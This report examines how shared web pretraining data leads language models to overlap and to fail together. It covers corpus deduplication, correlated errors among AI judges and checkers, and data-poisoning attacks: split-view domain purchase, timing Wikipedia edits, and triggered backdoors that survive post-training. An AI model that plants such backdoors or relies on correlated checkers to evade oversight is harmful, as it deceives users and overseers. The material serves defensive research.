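Two teams can select different pages from the same archive, so measuring how far their corpora overlap requires comparing them directly. Few such comparisons exist for English. Tokpanov and colleagues, at the AI company Zyphra, combined the Common Crawl part of an earlier version of Dolma, a large version of FineWeb's educational subset, their own previous dataset, and DCLM. They then removed documents that had a near-copy in a higher-ranked corpus, which cut about 11% of all tokens and 13% of all documents. DCLM ranked second, after the FineWeb subset, and lost 13% of its tokens, so roughly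 that share of DCLM was also in the FineWeb subset. The older Dolma text ranked last and lost 20% of its tokens.

These figures seem low for four corpora with a common origin. The strict matching rule is probably part of the reason, and the filters must also have selected many different pages. The figures also count repeated pages every time they appear. Tokpanov and colleagues found that about 80% of DCLM and of FineWeb's educational subset was internal duplicates, so a few much-repeated pages could raise or lower the measured overlap.

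A larger comparison gives a similar result. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open model project, combined 152 public datasets containing a total of 18.71 billion documents. Deduplicating them together removed 12% of the documents and 8% of the tokens. Held nevertheless says that many of the datasets are largely duplicates, often because they come from the same sources, and that a handful of organisations, including the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, produced most of the text. Such duplication is compatible with the removal figures if the duplicated datasets are mostly small or the big producers had already removed many duplicates themselves.

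The most detailed comparison covers languages other than English. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, applied the same quality filters to seven Arabic, five Turkish and six Hindi corpora and looked for near-copies with a similarity of at least 0.8. They report that over 40% of the Arabic tokens are duplicates between corpora. That figure is somewhat too high, because their procedure also removed repeats within a single corpus. Their counts of how many corpora each text appears in imply that copies between corpora made up about 30% of all the Arabic tokens, and that repeats within a corpus made up most of the remaining duplicates.

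Their counts also make it possible to calculate what share of each corpus had a near-copy in at least one of the others:

| Arabic corpus | Documents after filtering (millions) | Share with a near-copy in another corpus |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-2 | 57.2 | 56% |
| C4 | 44.9 | 53% |
| CulturaX | 68.1 | 51% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 64.1 | 37% |
| ArabicWeb24 | 36.8 | 28% |
| ClusterLab | 11.6 | 3% |
| FinePDFs | 0.7 | 1% |

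In the general web corpora at the top, around half of the documents also appear in other corpora. The share is lower for HPLT, which takes some of its text from the Internet Archive, though it reaches 53% in Hindi. FinePDFs, which contains text from PDF files instead of web pages, shares almost no documents with the other corpora.

Alrashed and Orabona treat agreement between corpora as independent votes for a document's quality, but some of the votes aren't independent. C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic text that the other corpora in the comparison lack, more than any other pair, and CulturaX draws partly on the multilingual version of C4. An analyst should separate this direct copying from cases where two teams independently chose the same page.

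No comparison includes a frontier developer's corpus. The English results suggest that developers who filter Common Crawl differently might share a modest part of their text, and the Arabic results suggest they could share as much as half. Either amount of overlap would be enough for a widely copied document to enter the training data of several models.

### Why separate crawls converge

A developer with its own crawler still has to choose which web addresses to visit, and links are the obvious guide. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure based on the links between them. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated this choice with pages from a 2024 snapshot. When the crawler could fetch only 10% of the pages, visiting sites in order of centrality reached roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de) as visiting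 them in random order. Two crawlers that both rank sites by links would narrow their selection in much the same way, even if they shared no data.

Common Crawl's permanent core of domains has a similar effect. Each crawl reaches the whole core but only some of the other domains, so the core makes up a larger share of a snapshot than of the pool of eligible domains. Paris and colleagues estimate that the core is 40% of the pool (κ = 0.4) and that a crawl reaches 78% of the other domains (c = 0.78). They give the core's share of a snapshot as κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c), which is about 46% with these estimates.

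A shared core increases overlap most when crawls are small. Suppose two crawlers each visit the whole core and an independently chosen random fifth of the other domains. Each then covers 52% of the pool, and they share 82% of their domains. If they had picked the same number of domains at random from the whole pool, they would share only 52%.

This assumes that different crawlers have the same core. Paris and colleagues think this core consists of well-linked pages that any reasonable policy would keep visible, which is plausible but hard to test without a private crawler's records. They also fit their model to the German Academic Web, an archive that starts from about 150 university and research home pages and follows links without ranking them. Its permanent core was only about 6%. The comparison isn't a clean test of ranking, though, because the German figure counts individual addresses,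 which disappear much faster than domains, and those crawls were six months apart instead of one.

Pages turn over faster than websites. Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 27% of the addresses in that crawl were new to the archive, somewhat fewer than in November. Two developers that downloaded different snapshots could therefore have nearly the same websites but rather different pages.

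Developers who use the same block list, such as one of those behind Dolma 3, exclude the same sites from their corpora. A list that wrongly blocked a reliable news site could leave several models with the same gap. None of the measures in the first table detects these shared omissions, because a document missing from both corpora is in neither A ∩ B nor A ∪ B. To find them, an analyst has to compare the block lists or look for known sites that are absent from every corpus.

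Quality classifiers probably affect overlap the most, since they discard the most. Su and colleagues say that the filtering behind DCLM and FineWeb's educational subset removes 90% of the data. Two teams filtering the same pages would keep the same tenth if they used the same classifier and cut-off, but would share only a tenth of what they kept if each chose its pages at random.

Shared classifiers can also lead developers with different crawls to train on the same websites. Ostendorff scored three million pages with ten public classifiers and found that differences between hosts (individual web servers, such as news.example.com) accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores. Differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest. A classifier therefore selects websites to a considerable degree, even though it scores one page at a time. If two developers fetched different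 pages from a high-scoring site, both would tend to keep their pages.

Classifiers currently have little effect on which pages Common Crawl fetches. Across 5.7 million hosts, the correlation between how thoroughly it had crawled a host and the host's share of high-quality pages was −0.08. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, proposes sampling about three pages from each host and then crawling the best-scoring hosts in depth. In simulations with small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per page fetched as crawling every host to the same depth. But if several crawlers adopted this method with the same public classifier, their data would start to converge before anyone had filtered it.

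### How one archive yields different corpora

Differences in processing reduce this overlap. The early choice of text extractor affects which pages survive as well as how they look, because the filters run only on the extracted text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extractors on the same web pages and passed the results through the DCLM pipeline. For 26.7% of domains, at least 60% of the surviving pages came from just one extractor, and for 7.6% of domains at least 80% did.

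Filters differ too. Su and colleagues found that conventional rules, such as limits on repetition, removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb's educational classifier rated high quality. Even classifiers meant for the same purpose can give conflicting scores. In Ostendorff's sample, the DCLM classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while a classifier from Nemotron-CC scored the English hosts higher. English corpora avoid much of this problem because their makers remove other languages separately, but the conflict shows how much a "quality" score depends on the examples a classifier learned from.

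These choices leave recognisable traces. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It distinguished C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It reached 88% when choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, a task on which two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72%, so the corpora differed in vocabulary and subject matter as well as layout.

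The differences also affect training. A small model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 54.8 on DCLM text, compared with 32.3 for one trained on DCLM. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) But distinguishable corpora are not necessarily independent. The experiment tested whether passages look different, and two corpora can look different while containing the same pages. For example, one of DCLM's most recognisable features is the extra line breaks that its extractor inserts, which don't affect whether a false claim gets into the corpus.

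Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens published in December 2026, shows how much training corpora can vary. To build it, Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, replaced the usual extraction rules and filters with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data. The model either turns a page's raw HTML into training text or discards the page. Running it on the whole archive would be too slow, so Liang trained a series of much smaller models to imitate it. They agreed with the original model on 94.6% of decisions about what to keep.

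The language model produced 13.5 times as many tokens from a fixed pool of Common Crawl pages as the DCLM method did, and 1.3 times as many as the Nemotron-CC method. Models trained on its output also predicted text better than models trained on either of the others. If the larger set contained every token that DCLM kept, the token-weighted Jaccard similarity between the two would be 1/13.5, or about 0.07, while the containment of DCLM in the larger set would be 1. Someone who saw only the Jaccard figure would think the two corpora were mostly unrelated, even though text planted in DCLM would be in both.

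Methods like this could reduce the sharing of filters if each developer wrote its own description, but they could also increase it. Liang has released the code and the small models, and downloading a finished filter takes less work than designing one, which is how DCLM's classifier spread.

### Where the measurements mislead

The biggest problem is that the most important corpora are closed. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, says that the large companies have "seemingly moved on" to their own crawlers while open models still rely on Common Crawl. If so, open corpora probably overlap more than frontier ones do. But they could also overlap less, because frontier developers can afford to keep much more of the web, and two very large collections are more likely to share a given page.

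Corpus sizes alone don't help much in measuring overlap. After deduplication, Microsoft had nearly twice as many Common Crawl pages as the Allen Institute. If the two counts are comparable, the Jaccard similarity can't be above 0.53, but Microsoft's collection could contain anywhere from none to all of the Allen Institute's pages.

It may be possible to estimate overlap even though developers keep their training data secret. Mansour and Heckel found that text generated by a model carries traces of the corpora it was trained on, and they used these traces to estimate each corpus's share of the training mix. The method needs samples of the candidate corpora, so it couldn't identify a private crawl, and post-training may blur the traces. More directly, developers could give an auditor MinHash values of their documents, which would let the auditor estimate overlap without reading the text. The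 companies would first have to agree on the MinHash settings.

Mirrored pages cause a different error. Many newspapers print the same agency report, and many sites copy Wikipedia, so two corpora can contain the same text from different addresses. Only matching by text counts this as overlap. That is the right method for assessing the risk from planted text, because a model learns the same thing from any copy. But copies elsewhere reduce the risk from losing a website or supplier, so it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of dependence.

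Much of the duplicated material is also worthless. Zyphra found that the large groups of near-copies in the Zyda-2 sources were usually text such as advertisements and licence agreements, and one group in DCLM contained nearly a million documents. An overlap figure made up mostly of such text would be a poor measure of whether two models learned the same facts. It's better to report overlap separately for subjects that matter, such as news or public health, and to count each group of copies once.

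The hardest error to correct is blaming a supplier, such as Common Crawl, for overlap that comes from the web itself. Two companies that crawl independently will both fetch popular reference sites and government pages. Replacing Common Crawl would leave that overlap in place, and an attacker who edited one of those pages could still affect both companies' training data.

Technical flaws can help identify a shared supplier. If two corpora contain the same long document and it is cut off at Common Crawl's old size limit in both, they probably got it from Common Crawl. Capture dates would be better evidence, because two separate crawlers would rarely fetch thousands of pages at the same moments. Open corpora often keep these dates, but the public summaries from frontier developers give at most a date range, which is too coarse to show whether developers used the same archive or crawled the same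 pages separately.

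## Testing whether shared data makes models fail alike

Models from two developers can train on many of the same pages and still make different mistakes, because training is partly random and each company does its own post-training. They can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the pages. So it takes experiments to show whether a data monoculture, in which many models learn from largely the same text, leads to common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent systems fail together from one cause.

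The basic test is to give several models the same questions and check whether they get the same ones wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose two models each get a share p of the questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both err on p² of the questions. If their errors have a correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the models always err on the same questions, the rate is:

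joint error = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two errors. If two models each err on p = 5% of questions and their errors are independent, they err together on 0.25% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, they err together on 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%, more than ten times as often. For models with different error rates, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the general form p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

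Correlated errors weaken any plan that uses one model to check another. If a second model answers each question and a person steps in only when the two disagree, the check misses a share p + r(1 − p) of the first model's errors, where p is each model's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. This assumes that two wrong answers always match. At p = 5%, the check misses 5% of the errors if the models are independent and 52.5% if r = 0.5. As the models get more accurate, p shrinks and the missed share approaches r, so the check still misses about half of the remaining errors if r stays at 0.5.

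The assumption that two wrong models give the same answer holds for yes-or-no questions. When a question has many possible wrong answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the reviewer.

Adding correlated models helps less than adding independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics in which k models with average correlation r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. At r = 0.5, nine models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above two.

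### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

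Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers, and human test-takers would converge on those too. The 60% figure also isn't r, because it leaves out how often the models err on the same question.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of agreement between models that corrects for their accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. CAPA is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is calculated from the two models' accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Zero means that the models agree no more than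 independent ones would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy.

They also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even when they controlled for the graded model's true accuracy (partial correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

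In a 2026 study of newer models, Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation (r) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli's figures imply that the judges all gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of those 51, so a reviewer who looked at disagreements would have had a chance to catch the other 22. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of human labels, and some of the pairs are ambiguous.

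*SynthAVE* (2026), which tests methods for labelling products in online shops, reports a similar result: 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36, worth about 2.6 independent votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured correlations among 15 models on two sets of benchmark questions. These studies and Gorbett's also compare pairs from the same model family with pairs from different ones:

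| Study | Task | r within a family | r across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE | Judging product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen | Mix of four standard benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True-or-false claims, read from the models' internal activity | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Choosing a checker from another developer therefore helps, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.53 to 0.34 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 2.8% to 1.9%. For independent models, that rate would be 0.25%.

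Even this gain can disappear if the second model is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and measured how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them; with another, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Errors were less correlated across families with both methods, but how often both models err also depends on each model's own error rate, and those rates varied a great deal from pair to pair.

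Researchers have also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. This gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently believe the same falsehood.

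An independent check also needs enough authority to change decisions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven AI judges in which a signal from a different procedure replaced one judge. The substitution changed no decisions when at least five judges agreed, but it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when they had split four to three. A panel agrees on the errors that most models share, so a check meant to catch those errors would need the power to stop a decision or call in a person.

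Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model that got the problem right.

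*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts are too low, even if the forecasters worked independently.

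### Similar answers that aren't errors

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests from real chats that had no single right answer, collecting 50 responses per model to each request. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the average similarity between different models' responses was 71% to 82%. Some models also produced the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised an iPhone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text as possible causes, but don't claim to know the cause.

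The percentages are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues give a baseline of 10% to 20%, but it comes from randomly paired responses, and two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a product description. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, high enough to count as alike in the original study. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline accounts for only part of the effect. Neither study compared the models with people given the same requests.

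In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compares models without embeddings by asking for one-word answers. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times each, including releases as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

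"Oak" is a good answer, so this isn't evidence of shared errors, but it does bear on the role of data. If models simply repeated whatever is most common in their training text, the most frequent word should usually win, but it won in only 14 of the 96 categories. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to how common each word is would have produced the winning answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. Parikh used general word frequencies because the real training corpora aren't available. In open models with saved intermediate versions, the biggest shift toward the winning answer came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Other researchers whom Parikh cites argue that this stage amplifies a preference the pretrained model already has, which would leave some role for the web text.

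### The theory of monoculture

The usual argument against monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm without any such shock. They studied decision-makers, such as employers choosing among applicants, who can each use their own judgement or a shared algorithm. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's judgement, the group's decisions can get worse overall if everyone adopts it. Roughly speaking, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can still get an offer from another, but not if both use the same ranking.

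Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

The loss isn't always large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the harm in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. That is only partly reassuring for security, because firms that all overlook the same good applicant still hire someone else, whereas nothing offsets the error when several models all miss the same forged document.

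In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from a shared algorithm to shared components. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will fail the same people more often. To measure this, they divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would predict.

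The data experiment used financial and census records. The researchers compared models that all trained on the same n records with models that each had their own n records from the same source. They repeated this for four types of model and averaged the results over 25 trials. The models with shared records usually failed the same people more often, although the two groups had almost identical overall error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In some cases the result was reversed, and the gap between the two conditions closed as the datasets grew.

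That last finding makes it hard to apply the experiment to language models, which train on trillions of tokens. Two very large random samples from one source are nearly interchangeable, so models trained on them would share the source's flaws even if the samples had no documents in common. The experiment also provides no evidence about what happens when the sources differ.

A second experiment, on shared models, gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues built image classifiers on one large pretrained model and found that these failed together less than classifiers trained from scratch on a small set of celebrity photographs. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the large model's broader data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of the small set.

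*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when sharing data must cause shared failure by separating errors due to the sample from errors due to randomness in training. If a type of case makes up one in 1,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on that sample may then fail on such cases, and retraining on it can't help because the sample lacks the necessary information. A sample of 5,000 misses the type only 0.7% of the time. When errors come from randomness in training, however, training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right.

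Web corpora are a harder case than this theory assumes because their gaps aren't random. If a site blocks every AI company's crawler, a crawl five times as large will still miss it.

### Other causes of agreement

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a high correlation between models' errors. Suppose one question in five is hard, and each model gets a random half of the hard questions wrong and none of the easy ones. Each model then has an error rate of 10%, and two models err together on 5% of questions, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. That gives r = 0.44, about as high as the figures for real models from different families, even though the models' mistakes on the hard questions are independent.

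In image recognition, the difficulty of the images may explain most of the agreement between models. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compares networks that differ in architecture, training method or only the random behaviour of the hardware. Their error consistency, a simpler measure related to CAPA, was about 0.7 whatever the researchers changed, because the networks largely agreed on which images were easy and which were difficult.

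Difficulty seems to explain less of why language models fail alike. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA hardly varied with question difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human labellers disagreed, and found that it accounted for at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. The human labellers amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on tasks where the models amounted to 2.2 to 2.5, which suggests that the models share something that people don't. But the questions that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people, so Kohli's measure could miss part of the effect of difficulty.

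Benchmark contamination, like question difficulty, makes models' errors overlap. If test questions and their answers have leaked onto the web, models trained on them get those questions right, and their errors cluster on the rest. Shared web data would cause this agreement, but an analyst could not infer from it whether the models share false beliefs.

A shared architecture appears to matter less than a shared developer. Goel and colleagues compared two versions of Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, with Meta's Llama 3.1. One version of Falcon3 uses a design called Mamba instead of the transformer design behind nearly all leading language models. Among models without post-training, the two Falcons had a CAPA of 0.06 despite their different designs, while the Falcon and Llama transformers had 0.04. The developer's data is one possible reason. This is a single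 comparison of small models, and all the values are low.

Post-training made a bigger difference. The CAPA between the Falcon and Llama transformers rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Goel and colleagues think developers may have used similar instruction data. If so, using separate web crawls would do little to reduce this part of the agreement.

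The rival explanation most relevant to security is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The student model can pick up the teacher's mistakes even if its own web data is clean, so distillation could explain agreement between models from companies that share no crawl or supplier. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Distillation could explain this, but one model could also be a modified copy of the other. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but that doesn't rule out distillation between companies.

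Distillation and shared web data should leave different patterns. A student model should resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models of similar accuracy, and it should repeat errors that originated with the teacher and appear nowhere on the web before the teacher's release. Shared web data should produce errors that researchers can find in pages older than either model. Both can contribute to the same error, as when a student picks up a false claim that its teacher learned from a web page.

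### Experiments that change the data

Comparing finished commercial models can't isolate the effect of shared training data on how they fail, because the models differ in many ways at once. Isolating it requires an experiment that changes only the training data.

The clearest evidence that shared data makes models fail alike comes from vision. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that two copies of one network trained on different image collections made less similar errors than two different networks trained on the same collection, so data mattered more than architecture. But one collection was a stylised version of the other that changed how the images looked, which is a much bigger difference than the one between two web corpora.

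In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 existing small language models, three for each of 25 pretraining corpora, gave them all the same post-training, and compared which prompts they failed to refuse. The average correlation between two models' failure rates across prompts was 0.78 when their corpora differed and 0.81 when they were pretrained separately on the same corpus. It was 0.98 for two copies of the same pretrained model with only the post-training repeated. Sharing a corpus therefore added 0.03, and sharing the pretraining run added another 0.17. The corpus had more effect on how often a model failed (p in the joint-error formula) than on how closely models' failures were correlated (r). It accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed, though with a wide margin of error.

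This is evidence against a strong version of the data monoculture argument, but it has two serious limits. Models learn when to refuse mostly in post-training, which was the same for all of them, so the result may not apply to factual errors. The corpora also weren't very different from one another. According to *DataDecide* (2025), which introduced the pretrained models, they included Dolma, DCLM, RefinedWeb, C4, FineWeb, and filtered and mixed versions of these. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl. Switching from one corpus to another would have little effect if both contained many of the same pages.

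The measured correlations are good evidence that models from different companies fail together, but weak evidence that shared web data is the reason. An analyst can still use them to judge a plan for checking one model with another, since the checker misses shared errors whatever their cause. The correlations can't show how much diversifying the web data would help.

Researchers could run a better test by asking the DataDecide models factual questions whose answers are correct in some of the training corpora and wrong or missing in others. If shared data causes shared errors, models should fail on the same questions mainly when their corpora share the same errors or gaps. In a stricter test, researchers would train new models with the same architecture and post-training on crawls of separate sets of websites, then compare their errors with those of models that share a crawl.

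Even a reliable value of r would be an average over ordinary questions. Someone who plants a false claim succeeds if models repeat that one claim, and every model could repeat it without noticeably changing the average.

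## Estimating how far planted text would spread

Text planted on the web can influence a model only if a crawler fetches the page, the developer's filters keep it, and the model learns enough from it that the effect survives post-training. Researchers have estimated rates for each step, mostly with small models and open data. Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of exposure, although they come from different experiments and aren't fully comparable.

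### Two ways into a published dataset

Poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Much of the early research assumed that the attacker had already placed material in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker with little money or skill could do so, and described two methods that government guidance has since adopted as categories.

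Split-view poisoning affects datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Each user downloads the content separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can choose what later users download from it. Large image datasets are often distributed as lists because storing and redistributing the pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year. The table gives their figures from 2022 and 2023 for some of the datasets they studied.

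| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Minimum share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% |

To test the effect, researchers trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) for each target. The model mislabeled a chosen picture for six of ten targets. In a second test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

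Split-view poisoning doesn't work against a Common Crawl snapshot or a corpus such as FineWeb, because these contain the text itself and everyone downloads the same files.

Frontrunning, the other method, targets datasets that take regular snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia, often within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Wikipedia copied its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to land just before the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have got malicious changes into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they checked, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits to Wikipedia, and they say that account bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these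 figures.

The English figure matters less than it used to. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined it with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an early Olmo dataset and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of those documents. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites would raise that share, as would training on Wikipedia several times.

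The reviewers of the 2023 paper objected that both attacks work only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. They also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning against CC-3M or LAION-400M, and found none.

More recently, hostile text has turned up in Common Crawl, an archive that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all used. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Two are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves text and code containing deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, and one tarpit page had entered FineWeb. The people running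 these tools want to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data in general, so the number of documents is little evidence of whether any model changed.

### How much it takes to change a model

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary training in helpfulness and safety.

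Three of the four planted behaviours lasted. Two of these were backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, and the other made it repeat private text from its prompt. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over a rival, or give the wrong answer to a factual comparison, for any user who asked. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably last.

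Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as well as clean ones, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it. This backdoor also lasted when only 0.001% of the training text, or a million tokens, was poisoned. The researchers didn't test the other behaviours at such low rates.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, and the planted behaviour was again to output gibberish after a trigger. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the corpus instead, larger corpora would be safer because the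 attacker would have to plant more text. For Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which had 30 trillion pretraining tokens, a 0.1% share would be 30 billion tokens.

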